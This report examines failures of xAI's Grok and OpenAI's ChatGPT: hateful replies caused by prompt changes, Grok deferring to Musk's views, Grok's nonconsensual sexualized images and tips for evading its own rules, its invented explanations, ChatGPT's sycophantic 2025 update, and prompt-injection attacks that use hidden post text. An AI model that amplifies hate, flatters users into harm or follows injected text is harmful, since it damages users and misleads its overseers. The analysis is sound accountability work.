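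xAI blamed three instructions. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not fear offending "people who are politically correct". The next told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last asked it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever leanings a thread already showed, including hate speech.

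The instruction to reflect a post's tone is the most convincing explanation, because it accounts for the escalation in the replies. Each hostile message became part of the next input, as in Bing Chat's long conversations, and Grok had been instructed to match that message's tone.

Gizmodo (2025) collected antisemitic replies from July 6, the day before the update that xAI blamed. The restored lines cannot have caused those replies, though the published changes of that weekend might have. xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model" (quoted in Blaze Media's *Grok issues a formal apology*). That is true in that the update did not alter the model. However, the programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, argued that a prompt tweak could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so Grok's model must have had weaker safeguards to begin with. His claim about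 other models is probably too strong, but post-training does affect how far a model will follow a bad instruction.

### The published prompt and the lines xAI blamed

Before the post-mortem, most outsiders blamed the "politically incorrect" instruction, which anyone could read on GitHub. Willison also guessed that this instruction and the line about media bias had caused the problem. After the post-mortem came out, he found that the text xAI blamed appeared nowhere in the history of the company's published prompts.

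| Instruction | In the published prompts? | Who blamed it | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not shy away from well-substantiated, politically incorrect claims | Yes | Reporters and, at first, Willison | Removed it on July 8, then published a revised version |
| Tell it like it is, without fear of offending the politically correct | No | xAI | Removed it with the old code |
| Reflect the tone, context and language of the post | No | xAI | Removed it with the old code |
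| Reply like a human and keep it engaging | No | xAI | Removed it with the old code |

Reporters may have been partly right. The published instruction was live at the same time and encouraged similar language. xAI removed it during the crisis but soon restored a version of it. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims" supported them. This suggests that xAI either did not consider the line the main cause or valued it enough to accept some risk.

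The published files differed from the live instructions, which shows a basic weakness in publishing prompts as a safeguard. Software assembles the text the model receives for each reply, sometimes from several files, and a published file shows only part of it. If other code adds old instructions, the file is still accurate but misleads readers about what the model receives. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating the public files "clearly not adequate" and recommended that xAI update them automatically whenever it deploys a new prompt. This would help if the automatic copy included everything the code added.

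Publishing the prompt gave people some warning. The Verge reported the "politically incorrect" instruction on July 7, a day before the worst posts. But the change was already live when people read about it, and comments on a public page cannot stop a release unless someone inside the company acts on them.

Outsiders can also test answers directly. *Don't Change My View* (2025) examines a method of auditing models for ideological shifts. For one test, the researchers wrote a second version of Grok 4's published prompt that favored a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggested that the method works on long, realistic prompts as well as short artificial ones. A single altered prompt is weak evidence, but such tests could reveal a change that never appears on GitHub.

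### How the May promises held up in July

xAI kept its promise to publish prompts in part. It created the GitHub collection, and the weekend's edits appeared there, but the lines it later blamed did not.

The promise of review is harder to assess. xAI had called the May edit unauthorized, but it described the July change as an update to its code. If someone reviewed that update, they missed that it would bring back old instructions. If nobody did, either the rule covered edits to the prompt but not to the code that builds it, or staff did not follow the rule. In any of these cases, it would have helped to have software compare the full instructions before and after the update and require a person to approve any difference.

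Such a comparison would have flagged the old lines without any test of Grok's politics. A test of Grok's behavior would have needed some hostile threads, because the instruction to match a post's tone does little harm when the post is friendly. Microsoft's experience with Tay had made the need for such tests obvious nine years earlier.

The monitoring also fell short. The company said it noticed the bad responses on the morning of July 8 and immediately began investigating. The update had gone live at 11 PM the night before and lasted 16 hours, until about 3 PM, so Grok stayed online for at least about three hours after staff noticed the problem. Microsoft also took about 16 hours to withdraw Tay but, unlike xAI, had not promised a round-the-clock team.

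Finding the cause can reasonably take hours, but xAI could have switched Grok off or returned to the previous day's software without knowing the cause, as soon as someone saw a post praising Hitler. A monitoring team is much less useful if it lacks the authority to do this.

On the evening of July 8, Grok's account also announced that xAI had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests an output filter. Gizmodo (2025) later reported that X briefly suspended Grok again on August 11 over what it called "inappropriate posts". Musk wrote, "Man, we sure shoot ourselves in the foot a lot!" Grok gave users at least three contradictory reasons for the suspension, another sign that its explanations of its own failures are unreliable evidence.

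### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 on July 9, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon noticed that when they asked for its view on a controversial question, it sometimes searched X for what Musk had written. In an example Willison recorded, it looked for Musk's posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Hamas or Gaza before it answered. The interface displayed these searches, so anyone could watch them.

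xAI's explanation on July 15 did not involve a rogue employee or a bad instruction. It said that when someone asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own. Knowing that it was xAI's product, it then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. If this is right, nobody had to order Grok to follow Musk. The habit could arise from what the model had learned about itself and its maker, and no published prompt would have shown it.

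The previous week's scandal led to a related fault. Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the internet, found jokes about "MechaHitler", and sometimes gave a bad answer. Bing Chat had similarly found posts about its leaked instructions, and in both cases coverage of one failure contributed to another.

xAI first dealt with both problems by adding text to the prompt. One new line told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Another told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity. This time the changes appeared on GitHub. The Decoder reports that xAI also intended to correct the searches for Musk's posts in the model itself, which would be a more durable repair because prompt text can disappear in a later edit.

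### Whether the GitHub prompts are still current

The collection was still online well after the scandal. xAI listed it on its GitHub page in October 2025, and *grok-prompts*, an entry in SourcePulse's directory of open-source projects, described it about a year after its creation. But in July 2025 the public collection did not match the live bot's instructions. It is unclear whether xAI still updates the collection promptly, and outsiders have no reliable way to compare the files with the text the model receives.

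xAI faced another scandal in July 2026 after users found that Grok Build, its coding tool, could upload whole folders of their files to the company's storage. In response, xAI disabled the uploads, promised to delete the data, and released the tool's code, including its system prompts. Willison noticed that one prompt, for the assistant programs that the tool starts, included an instruction not to reveal its contents. The release let outsiders inspect far more than a prompt file would, but it was a single version with no history, so they could not see how the code had changed.

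### Offensive and nonsensical replies in 2026

Grok's text answers caused more trouble in 2026, mostly in response to users' requests. In March, people asked for "vulgar" comments, and it produced racist remarks about Hinduism and Islam. It also repeated the long-discredited claim that Liverpool football fans were to blame for the Hillsborough disaster, in which 97 of the club's supporters died. Mint's *Elon Musk’s X probes ‘racist, hate-filled’ content generated by Grok AI chatbot* describes the replies, drawing on an analysis by Sky News. X removed the posts that Sky News had flagged, but Mint saw no sign of a policy change to prevent more. The replies resembled those of July 2025, and whatever filter xAI had announced then did not stop them.

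In August users found an even simpler method, which was to get Grok to repeat text from their own X profiles. It posted a baseless accusation against Musk and a call for violence against him, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Rants 'ELON MUSK WATCHES CHILD PORN'* (2026). The method closely resembles Tay's "repeat after me" function, except that the words came from a profile.

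xAI had received warnings about related weaknesses. In December 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location, and that attackers could use such details to choose whom to mislead. He discussed the risks with xAI for weeks, but the company closed all his reports as "Informational". Two months later Fabian Stelzer showed that instructions hidden in a post could control Grok's answer to anyone who used a particular keyword. These attacks differ from the profile trick, but they all work because Grok reads text written by strangers. A general defense against such text would probably have helped with each.

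Grok's nonsensical replies began on August 19, 2026, mainly in a version called Grok Lite. One user asked for a PDF and got several paragraphs of unrelated words. The company called this a "rare temporary generation glitch" and pointed to a status page that showed no incidents, according to The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026). Some users said the gibberish continued after they refreshed the page, though TechCrunch could not reproduce it. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed the combined company SpaceXAI in August.

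A technical fault that turns sentences into random words has little in common with a political instruction, but the status page does point to a familiar gap in monitoring. A service can count as fully operational because it answers every question, even when some of the answers are useless.

### Poor change control or deliberate steering

The 2025 failures may have happened because xAI had poor change control, the procedures that decide who may alter a live product and what they must test first. Or the company may have been deliberately steering Grok toward its owner's views. The Decoder leans toward the second view and called the July explanation "a flimsy excuse".

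The direction of the edits is the best evidence that they were intended to favor Musk's views. The February instruction protected Musk and Trump from criticism. The May edit concerned a claim Musk had often promoted about South Africa, where he was born. It came in the same week that the first white South Africans admitted under Trump's refugee policy arrived in the United States. The weekend changes in July followed Musk's public complaints about Grok's answers. If careless edits were equally likely to favor or oppose his views, all three would favor them one time in eight. Three cases are too few to prove intent, especially since reporters were looking for this pattern, but carelessness alone does not explain it well.

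On another occasion, users shared extravagant praise of Musk from Grok, including answers collected by the Daily Dot in which he would beat the boxer Mike Tyson in a fight. This also fits the steering view, but it is weaker evidence because a model can favor its owner without an explicit instruction, as Grok 4 had done.

Good evidence also suggests that Musk did not tightly control Grok's answers. Platformer notes that Grok often contradicted him on immigration and transgender issues. In July, just after the update he had praised, Grok falsely blamed Trump's budget cuts for deaths in the Texas floods, and defended the claim when users corrected it. Someone trying to make Musk's politics persuasive would not have had Grok call itself "MechaHitler" or insert unrelated political claims into answers about baseball. Babuschkin denied that Musk was involved in the February edit, and no public evidence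 shows that Musk ordered the May one. An employee might have guessed what Musk wanted and acted alone.

Political steering and poor change control probably both contributed to the July failure. Musk had openly said that he wanted to change Grok's politics, and xAI published instructions that served this aim. The old lines about tone seem to have returned by accident. xAI kept editing Grok's political answers in order to steer them, and such crude edits reached the public because the company controlled changes poorly.

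Mandatory review can stop an employee who acts without permission or an update that restores old text, but not a change that xAI itself wants. To guard against such a change, outsiders would need to see everything the model receives and test its answers regularly, because xAI's May promises covered the prompt but not the model's training.

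## xAI: sexualized images from Grok since 2025

xAI blamed Grok's political failures in 2025 on edits that nobody had approved and on old text that came back by accident. Neither explanation fits the millions of sexualized images that Grok posted on X the following winter, because xAI had released the features behind them on purpose. In August 2025 it launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting for adult content, and in December it let all X users edit photographs with Grok. Many of the people harmed had not asked the chatbot for anything. They had posted a photograph of themselves, a stranger asked Grok to undress them, and Grok posted the result publicly underneath.

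### The warning in August 2025

Grok Imagine makes pictures from text and turns them into short, realistic clips. Ticong (2025), in *From Taylor to Scarlett*, quotes Musk as saying it was "optimized for maximum fun". Within days, The Verge reported problems with its "spicy" setting in *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025). A deepfake is a realistic fake image or video of a real person. The reporter, Jess Weatherbed, got topless videos of Swift the first time she used the tool, without asking for nudity. Gizmodo then obtained explicit deepfakes of other famous women, while the videos it got of men only showed them taking off their shirts, according to *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, an article in the newsletter The Present Age.

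Several groups warned at the time that this would lead to abuse. RAINN, the largest American organization against sexual violence, did so in *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*. Consumer Federation of America (2025) and other consumer groups asked for an official investigation. Firstpost's *Grok’s at it again* reports that Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft legislation on pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that the results were misogyny "by design".

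xAI's most visible response was to widen access. The consumer groups' request cites a 9to5Mac article of August 7, two days after Weatherbed's, which reported that Grok Imagine was now free for everyone. The timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by a European nonprofit, lists no new restriction between August and January. xAI may have adjusted its filters without announcing it, but if so, the change did little to prevent what happened in December.

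According to TechCentral.ie, Musk later defended the setting by saying it allowed only upper-body nudity, in line with R-rated American films. This defense covers how much nudity the tool may show, but not whether the people shown have agreed to it, as actors in R-rated films have.

### Image editing on X

In the surge on X, people tagged Grok's account under a photograph and asked for a change. This did not depend on the spicy setting, which belonged to the separate Grok Imagine tool. According to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia, xAI opened image generation and editing to all users in December 2025 (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The Independent dates the editing feature to December 29. But AI Forensics found that requests to undress people had been growing throughout the month, so the feature probably made an existing practice easier rather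 than starting it.

Copyleaks, which detects AI-generated content, traced the trend to adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualized images of themselves as marketing, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children*. Other users then requested such images of people who had not consented.

The way people normally use Grok on X made this worse. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account between December 25 and January 1. About 95% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies were under someone else's post. This shows that an altered photograph would usually appear where the person in it and her followers could see it. The figures do not measure harassment, because they cover every use of the bot, including posts that did not ask for images. Image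 requests made up at least a quarter of the posts.

On December 31 Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Over the nine days from that date Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, according to a New York Times analysis, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Musk's post was probably not the only cause of the rise, since the editing feature had launched two days before it.

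### How many of the images were sexualized

Four independent counts cover the surge. Bouchaud used a Google Gemini model to classify 20,000 images and confirmed the proportions by checking 100 of them by hand. The nonprofit Center for Countering Digital Hate drew a random sample from about 4.6 million images. The Times used one AI model to find images of women and another to identify the sexual ones, then checked a selection by hand. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analyzed a full day of posts from Grok's account and found about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* (2026) reports her share of 85%.

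| Count | Period | Images examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 to January 1 | 20,000 | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 | Men, women or children in sexual positions or revealing clothing | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41% |
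| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day of posts by Grok's account | Sexually suggestive or undressed people | 85% |

Different definitions probably explain much of the spread. Applied to all the images, the Times's share gives 1.8 million sexualized images of women, and the Center's gives about 3 million of anyone. Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that the Center's definition includes ordinary swimwear and that its researchers could not determine who had consented, because they did not see the original photographs or the requests. The 3 million is therefore not a count of victims. The Times's figure is safer to quote, and works out to about 8,300 images an hour, close to Oh's result. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* gave Oh's hourly figure as a daily total, understating the rate by a factor of 24.

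The figures for children are less certain. The Center found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone means the true number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging age from a picture adds more error. Bouchaud reported that 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger, but most of these people were not in minimal attire. A manual check found 30 images in which they were. That is a lower rate than the Center's, and most of the sample was from an earlier period. Even at the lower rate, a total of 4.6 million images would include thousands of this kind.

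### The limits of January 2026

The company responded with three measures:

1. On January 8 or 9 (sources differ), X limited image creation and editing through Grok's account to paying users.
2. On January 14, it announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing. This applied to everyone, including subscribers.
3. In the same statement, it announced a regional block on generating images of people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire" wherever that is illegal. Channels TV's *Musk’s Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) reports that this covered all users of Grok and X.

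Limiting image generation to paying users significantly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues, but it left the capability in place. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of image generation before the change and virtually all of it afterward.

The editing block seems to have worked reasonably well on Grok's account. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by January 13 and 14. The company announced the block only late on January 14, so it had probably tightened its restrictions earlier. A week later, the account was ignoring most such requests, although it still granted some for slightly less revealing clothes.

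The limits were much weaker outside the account. PBS News' *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (2026), an Associated Press report, found on January 15 that free users could still edit images elsewhere on X and on Grok's website and app. A free account in California could also generate images of people in bikinis. This does not prove the regional block had failed, because the company had not said which places the block covered.

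Reuters ran the most careful test of the chatbot, described in Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain submitted clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and told Grok that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images for 45 of 55 requests between January 14 and 16, and for 29 of 43 on January 27 and 28. With so few requests, the drop from 82% to 67% is too small to show that xAI had improved anything. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests every time. At least one of the reporters who succeeded was in London, so the regional block evidently did not cover the chatbot in Britain, where people who create such images can face prosecution.

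Later reports, including one described in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, suggest that the problem continued. Investigators for Virginia's attorney general found that Grok applied its rules inconsistently and sometimes told users how to evade them, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Sued Over Alleged Grok Profits* (2026). These findings come from a party to a lawsuit and include no failure rate, so they cannot show whether Grok complied less often than in January.

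A block on one account protects the people whose pictures would have appeared there, which matters because public replies did much of the harm. But it does not train the model to refuse. If xAI had retrained the model, the model would probably also have refused on the website and in the app.

### The apology "by Grok"

Much of the early coverage reported that Grok had apologized, although xAI itself had not. A post on Grok's account expressed deep regret for an image, generated on December 28, of two young girls in sexualized clothing. It called this "a failure in safeguards" and said that xAI was reviewing the matter. The Present Age points out that Grok wrote the post because a user had prompted it to write about the incident. A language model will write an apology when asked for one, so the post is not evidence that anyone at xAI regretted the incident or was reviewing it.

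Newsweek's headline nevertheless said that Grok "Apologizes", and Reuters's said that Grok had cited lapses in safeguards. Reuters asked xAI itself for comment and received the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

As other outlets repeated the generated text, its origin became harder to see. On January 3, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) still attributed a promise to fix "lapses in safeguards" to a post by Grok. Another generated reply had called the images of minors "isolated cases", which was badly wrong. A month later, Malwarebytes' *Grok continues producing sexualized images after promised fixes* (2026) reported that xAI had described the problem as an "isolated" lapse and said it was urgently fixing it. Readers could reasonably conclude that the company had admitted a fault, estimated its extent and promised to fix it, when all of these claims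 came from its chatbot.

Judging whether a company learned from a failure starts with the cause the company named, so it matters whether the explanation came from the company or its chatbot. Grok had already generated contradictory explanations for its own suspension in August 2025. Its account of a failure in xAI's safeguards may be right, but it does not commit xAI to anything.

### What the company itself said

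In early January, Musk and an X spokesperson said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On January 14, according to NDTV's *Literally Zero*, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok, and added "Literally zero". He also said that Grok generates images only when users ask and refuses illegal requests.

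TechRadar's *It will refuse to produce anything illegal* notes that Musk's denial covered only naked images of minors, while the complaint concerned sexualized images of minors more broadly. Even that denial was doubtful, because Wired had reported a week earlier that the web version of Grok was producing explicit images that included apparent children, according to a chronology by Futurism (2026).

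xAI, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), gave a fuller defense in November 2026, after Oregon and Virginia sued it. In a statement quoted in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026), the company blamed "bad actors" who had worked aggressively to get around its safeguards, and said that it had "acted promptly" to tighten them. It also said that automated classifiers now check every request before Grok generates an image and every image afterward.

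AI Forensics found that users had not needed to circumvent anything during the surge on X, because simple requests worked. The claim about bad actors therefore does not describe that surge. It may fit some other cases, since Virginia alleges that people traded methods for defeating what limits Grok had.

Whether the company acted promptly depends on the starting date. The first limit came 11 or 12 days after the image of December 28. The editing block came 17 days after that image, but more than five months after The Verge's article in August. At the Center's average rate, each day of delay added about 270,000 sexualized images. By comparison, in July 2025 xAI disabled Grok on X within 16 hours of a bad update.

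### A missing check or a product choice

In July 2025 a bad update reached the public because nobody had tested its effects properly. Oregon's complaint alleges a similar failure here, saying that Grok lacked adequate filtering, outside evaluation and testing before release. No court has ruled on this, but the Reuters results make it plausible. If Grok granted 82% of such requests even after the first curbs, a tester making three would have had more than a 99% chance of seeing the fault. Rival chatbots' refusals show that the problem was solvable.

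Yet much of what happened looks intended. Virginia's lawsuit notes that xAI had marketed Grok from the start as willing to answer "spicy questions" that other systems reject. It also cites xAI's published system prompts, which told Grok to "assume good intent" and placed few restrictions on sexual content. According to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, a group of state attorneys general had already written in January that the ability to make such images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". These accusations come from the company's opponents, but the marketing and the setting's name are public.

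Offering adult content is a defensible choice for a company. The Independent's *What you need to know about Grok and the controversies surrounding it* reports that OpenAI had also planned to allow erotica for verified adults from December 2025, but had not done so by mid-January. A company can offer adult content without producing sexualized pictures of real people who never agreed to them, let alone of children. xAI's own policy prohibited such images of minors, and nothing public suggests that the company wanted them, so a missing check is the better explanation for those images.

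In the cases involving adults, xAI might have overlooked in early August what its tool would do with a famous woman's likeness. xAI knew after The Verge published the result, but it still gave everyone on X image editing without a working safeguard for real people. The December failure repeated both Grok's behavior and the missing check from August, and by then omitting the check was a product choice. The review xAI promised in May 2025 would have helped only if a reviewer could have held back a feature that the company's owner was promoting.

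## OpenAI: ChatGPT behavior changes after model updates

xAI released the features behind Grok's sexualized images on purpose. OpenAI's best-known ChatGPT failures mostly arrived by accident, in updates that were supposed to make the chatbot more pleasant, faster or more concise. OpenAI changes ChatGPT's manner every few weeks, and people who talk to it daily notice shifts in tone that a test of mathematics or coding would miss.

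### Lazy answers and meaningless ones

In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy. It outlined code instead of writing it, or told people to finish a task themselves. In a December post on X, OpenAI acknowledged the complaints and said that it had not updated the model since November 11, that the laziness was not intentional, and that model behavior can be unpredictable. In January 2024 it gave developers a new version of GPT-4 Turbo, which it said would leave fewer tasks unfinished, but it did not say what had caused the problem.

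On February 20, 2024, ChatGPT began answering ordinary questions with meaningless strings of words. OpenAI fixed the problem by the next day. According to the company's status page, an optimization had introduced a bug in the software that runs the model. A language model represents pieces of words as numbers, and on certain arrangements of graphics chips the software calculated slightly wrong numbers, which turned into the wrong words. The trained model was fine, so retraining it would not have helped. Testers could have missed the bug if their machines used a different arrangement of chips. When Grok produced similar gibberish in 2026, xAI's status page showed no incident.

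Another accident shows that complaints about lazy answers can be right. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time on two settings on January 10, 2026, because users preferred faster answers. The update also unintentionally shortened it on a third setting, Extended, which people choose when they want more careful work. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4, so for 25 days these users got less thinking than they had selected. Like xAI's July 2025 update, this one had an unintended effect, which comparing all the settings before and after would have revealed.

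### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI started releasing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24, 2025. Many of its compliments were silly, and people mocked them on social media, but others could have done harm. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT supplied. According to Infobae (2026), a person on Reddit said the chatbot had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

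Stories like these are hard to verify, but OpenAI has described equally serious behavior. In its second post-mortem, published on May 2, the company acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

On April 29, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying subscribers would follow, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025).

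In its first post-mortem, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It had adjusted the model to make its default personality feel "more intuitive and effective", without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Willison (2025) found the post "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had published one at all. The post gave a plausible cause but did not explain why OpenAI's tests had missed the problem.

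The May post-mortem filled much of that gap. OpenAI said the update had included better use of ChatGPT's memory of the user and of fresher data, as well as the signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal.

### How a small weight changes the winning answer

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a user shares a weak business plan and the model can give either a candid answer or a flattering one. The primary reward signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering answer 0.6. The signal based on user feedback scores the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering answer 0.9.

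Training combines the two signals. If user feedback has weight *w*, the primary signal has weight 1 − *w*, and the totals are:

- candid answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The flattering answer wins when 0.6 + 0.3*w* is greater than 0.8 − 0.4*w*. This happens once *w* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29.

| Weight on user feedback | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Winner |
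|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.66 | Candid |
| 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.68 | Candid, barely |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.69 | Flattering, barely |
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | Flattering |

This can happen even if nobody sets out to reward flattery. With user feedback weighted at 0.30, the primary signal makes up the other 70% of the total, but it scores the candid answer only 0.2 higher. User feedback scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher, so the flattering answer gets a slightly higher total. Training then makes that kind of answer more likely, and repeats this over many prompts.

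The example also shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail together. At a weight of 0.27, the candid answer narrowly wins. If better use of memory then let the model personalize its praise, raising the flattering answer's feedback score from 0.9 to 1.0, the threshold would fall from 2/7 (about 0.29) to 1/4, and the flattering answer would win. At a weight of 0.20, the candid answer would still win even with the memory change. OpenAI said that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

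Real training involves many more signals, and OpenAI has not published how it weights them. The example shows why a modest change could have a large effect, but not how large the change was.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring responses to their evaluators' quirks instead of improving the responses. A thumbs-up records that someone was pleased at that moment, but doesn't capture later results, such as whether they lost money on a business plan.

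### Why four kinds of tests missed it

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways before releasing it to everyone:

1. Offline evaluations scored the model on fixed sets of prompts, covering subjects such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness.
2. Experts talked to the model in sessions that staff informally called "vibe checks".
3. Safety evaluations looked for dangerous answers and could block a launch.
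4. A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old one.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could stop a release, but they mostly tested for harm by malicious users. Flattery harms users who may have asked for nothing improper. Microsoft's testers seem to have made the opposite assumption in 2016 and prepared Tay mainly for people who wanted a pleasant chat. OpenAI did test answers about suicide and health, but it had used its evaluations of hallucination (invented facts) and deception mainly to track progress and seldom to block a launch.

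A more basic flaw was that the A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model to improve those ratings. A good result showed that the training had worked as designed, but it was weak evidence that the answers had become better for users, because any error in the reward signal also affected the test.

The expert testers were the only independent source of doubt, though some were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" but did not explicitly ask testers to look for it. It also had researchers studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model reflects a user's mood back at them, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

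So both the company and outside researchers knew about the general problem. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic, a rival AI company, reported that human raters sometimes prefer a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. In February 2025, a Stanford team released SycEval, a test of whether chatbots change their answers when a user disagrees.

A basic check for flattery could have been small. If the old model flattered users in 10% of test conversations and the new one in 20%, testers who gave each model 500 prompts would expect about 50 flattering answers from the old model and 100 from the new one, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. Deciding what counts as flattery is harder and requires a carefully written test, but that difficulty does not justify omitting the test.

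### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

Besides the sycophancy evaluations and the launch gate for behavior, OpenAI promised to give hands-on testing more weight in final decisions and to sometimes add an "alpha" phase in which volunteers tried a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

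OpenAI's most demanding promise was to let indirect measurements or testers' doubts block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. This rule would have stopped the April update if managers had followed it. Managers must still decide how strong a tester's doubt has to be, and OpenAI named no score or person in the post-mortem to decide this.

The first post-mortem had offered a different remedy, letting users choose among several default personalities. This is sensible, since one personality cannot please 500 million people, but each personality needs its own training. OpenAI later offered a "Nerdy" personality, and its training introduced another faulty reward signal, which led to the goblins.

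Monitoring worked better in June 2025. OpenAI withdrew an update to o4-mini, a small model, less than a week after releasing it because automated tools had detected more answers flagged for their content. The update was meant to improve the length of responses. The tools detected the fault without relying on angry posts, but still only after release.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as the new default and removed GPT-4o from the menu. In its launch announcement, OpenAI reported that the rate of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5 on prompts designed to draw out flattery. This kept its promise to measure sycophancy by the next major release.

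Many users found GPT-5 cold and missed GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI let paying subscribers switch back. It also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question" or "Great start". In a statement quoted by The Independent, the company said these were not flattery and that internal tests, for which it gave no figures, showed no rise in sycophancy from GPT-5's earlier personality.

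The model OpenAI brought back was still more than twice as sycophantic as GPT-5 by the company's own test, though it was not the April 25 version, which OpenAI had withdrawn for good. Faced with a choice between an improvement it had measured and what some of its most devoted customers wanted, OpenAI kept both products. This is defensible, because adults may have good reasons to prefer a warm chatbot, and removing one overnight can upset people who rely on it. But their attachment, like a thumbs-up rating, is poor evidence that the old model was good for them.

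A chatbot can have a warmer tone without giving worse advice. It can greet a question kindly and then tell the user that their business plan will fail. But users learn nothing from automatic praise such as "Good question" if the chatbot gives it to every question.

### The October 2025 update on distress

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's fast model, to recognize emotional distress and respond to it more safely. Twenty-four days later, it published *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a supplement to the technical report released with the model. The addendum reports that more than 170 mental health experts contributed to the update, which OpenAI credited with a sharp drop in poor replies.

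According to the release notes, ChatGPT had previously used a router, software that picks a model for each message, to send sensitive exchanges to slower reasoning models. After the update, OpenAI considered GPT-5 Instant just as good at handling them. The router would now send these exchanges to GPT-5 Instant whenever a user had selected a model that does not reason at length, such as GPT-4o. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could therefore be talking to GPT-5 when flattery was most dangerous.

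The improvement was now trained into the model and no longer depended only on a switch between models. Engineers can easily lose such a switch when they rebuild a product. They can also lose trained behavior, but they will notice the loss if they keep the tests.

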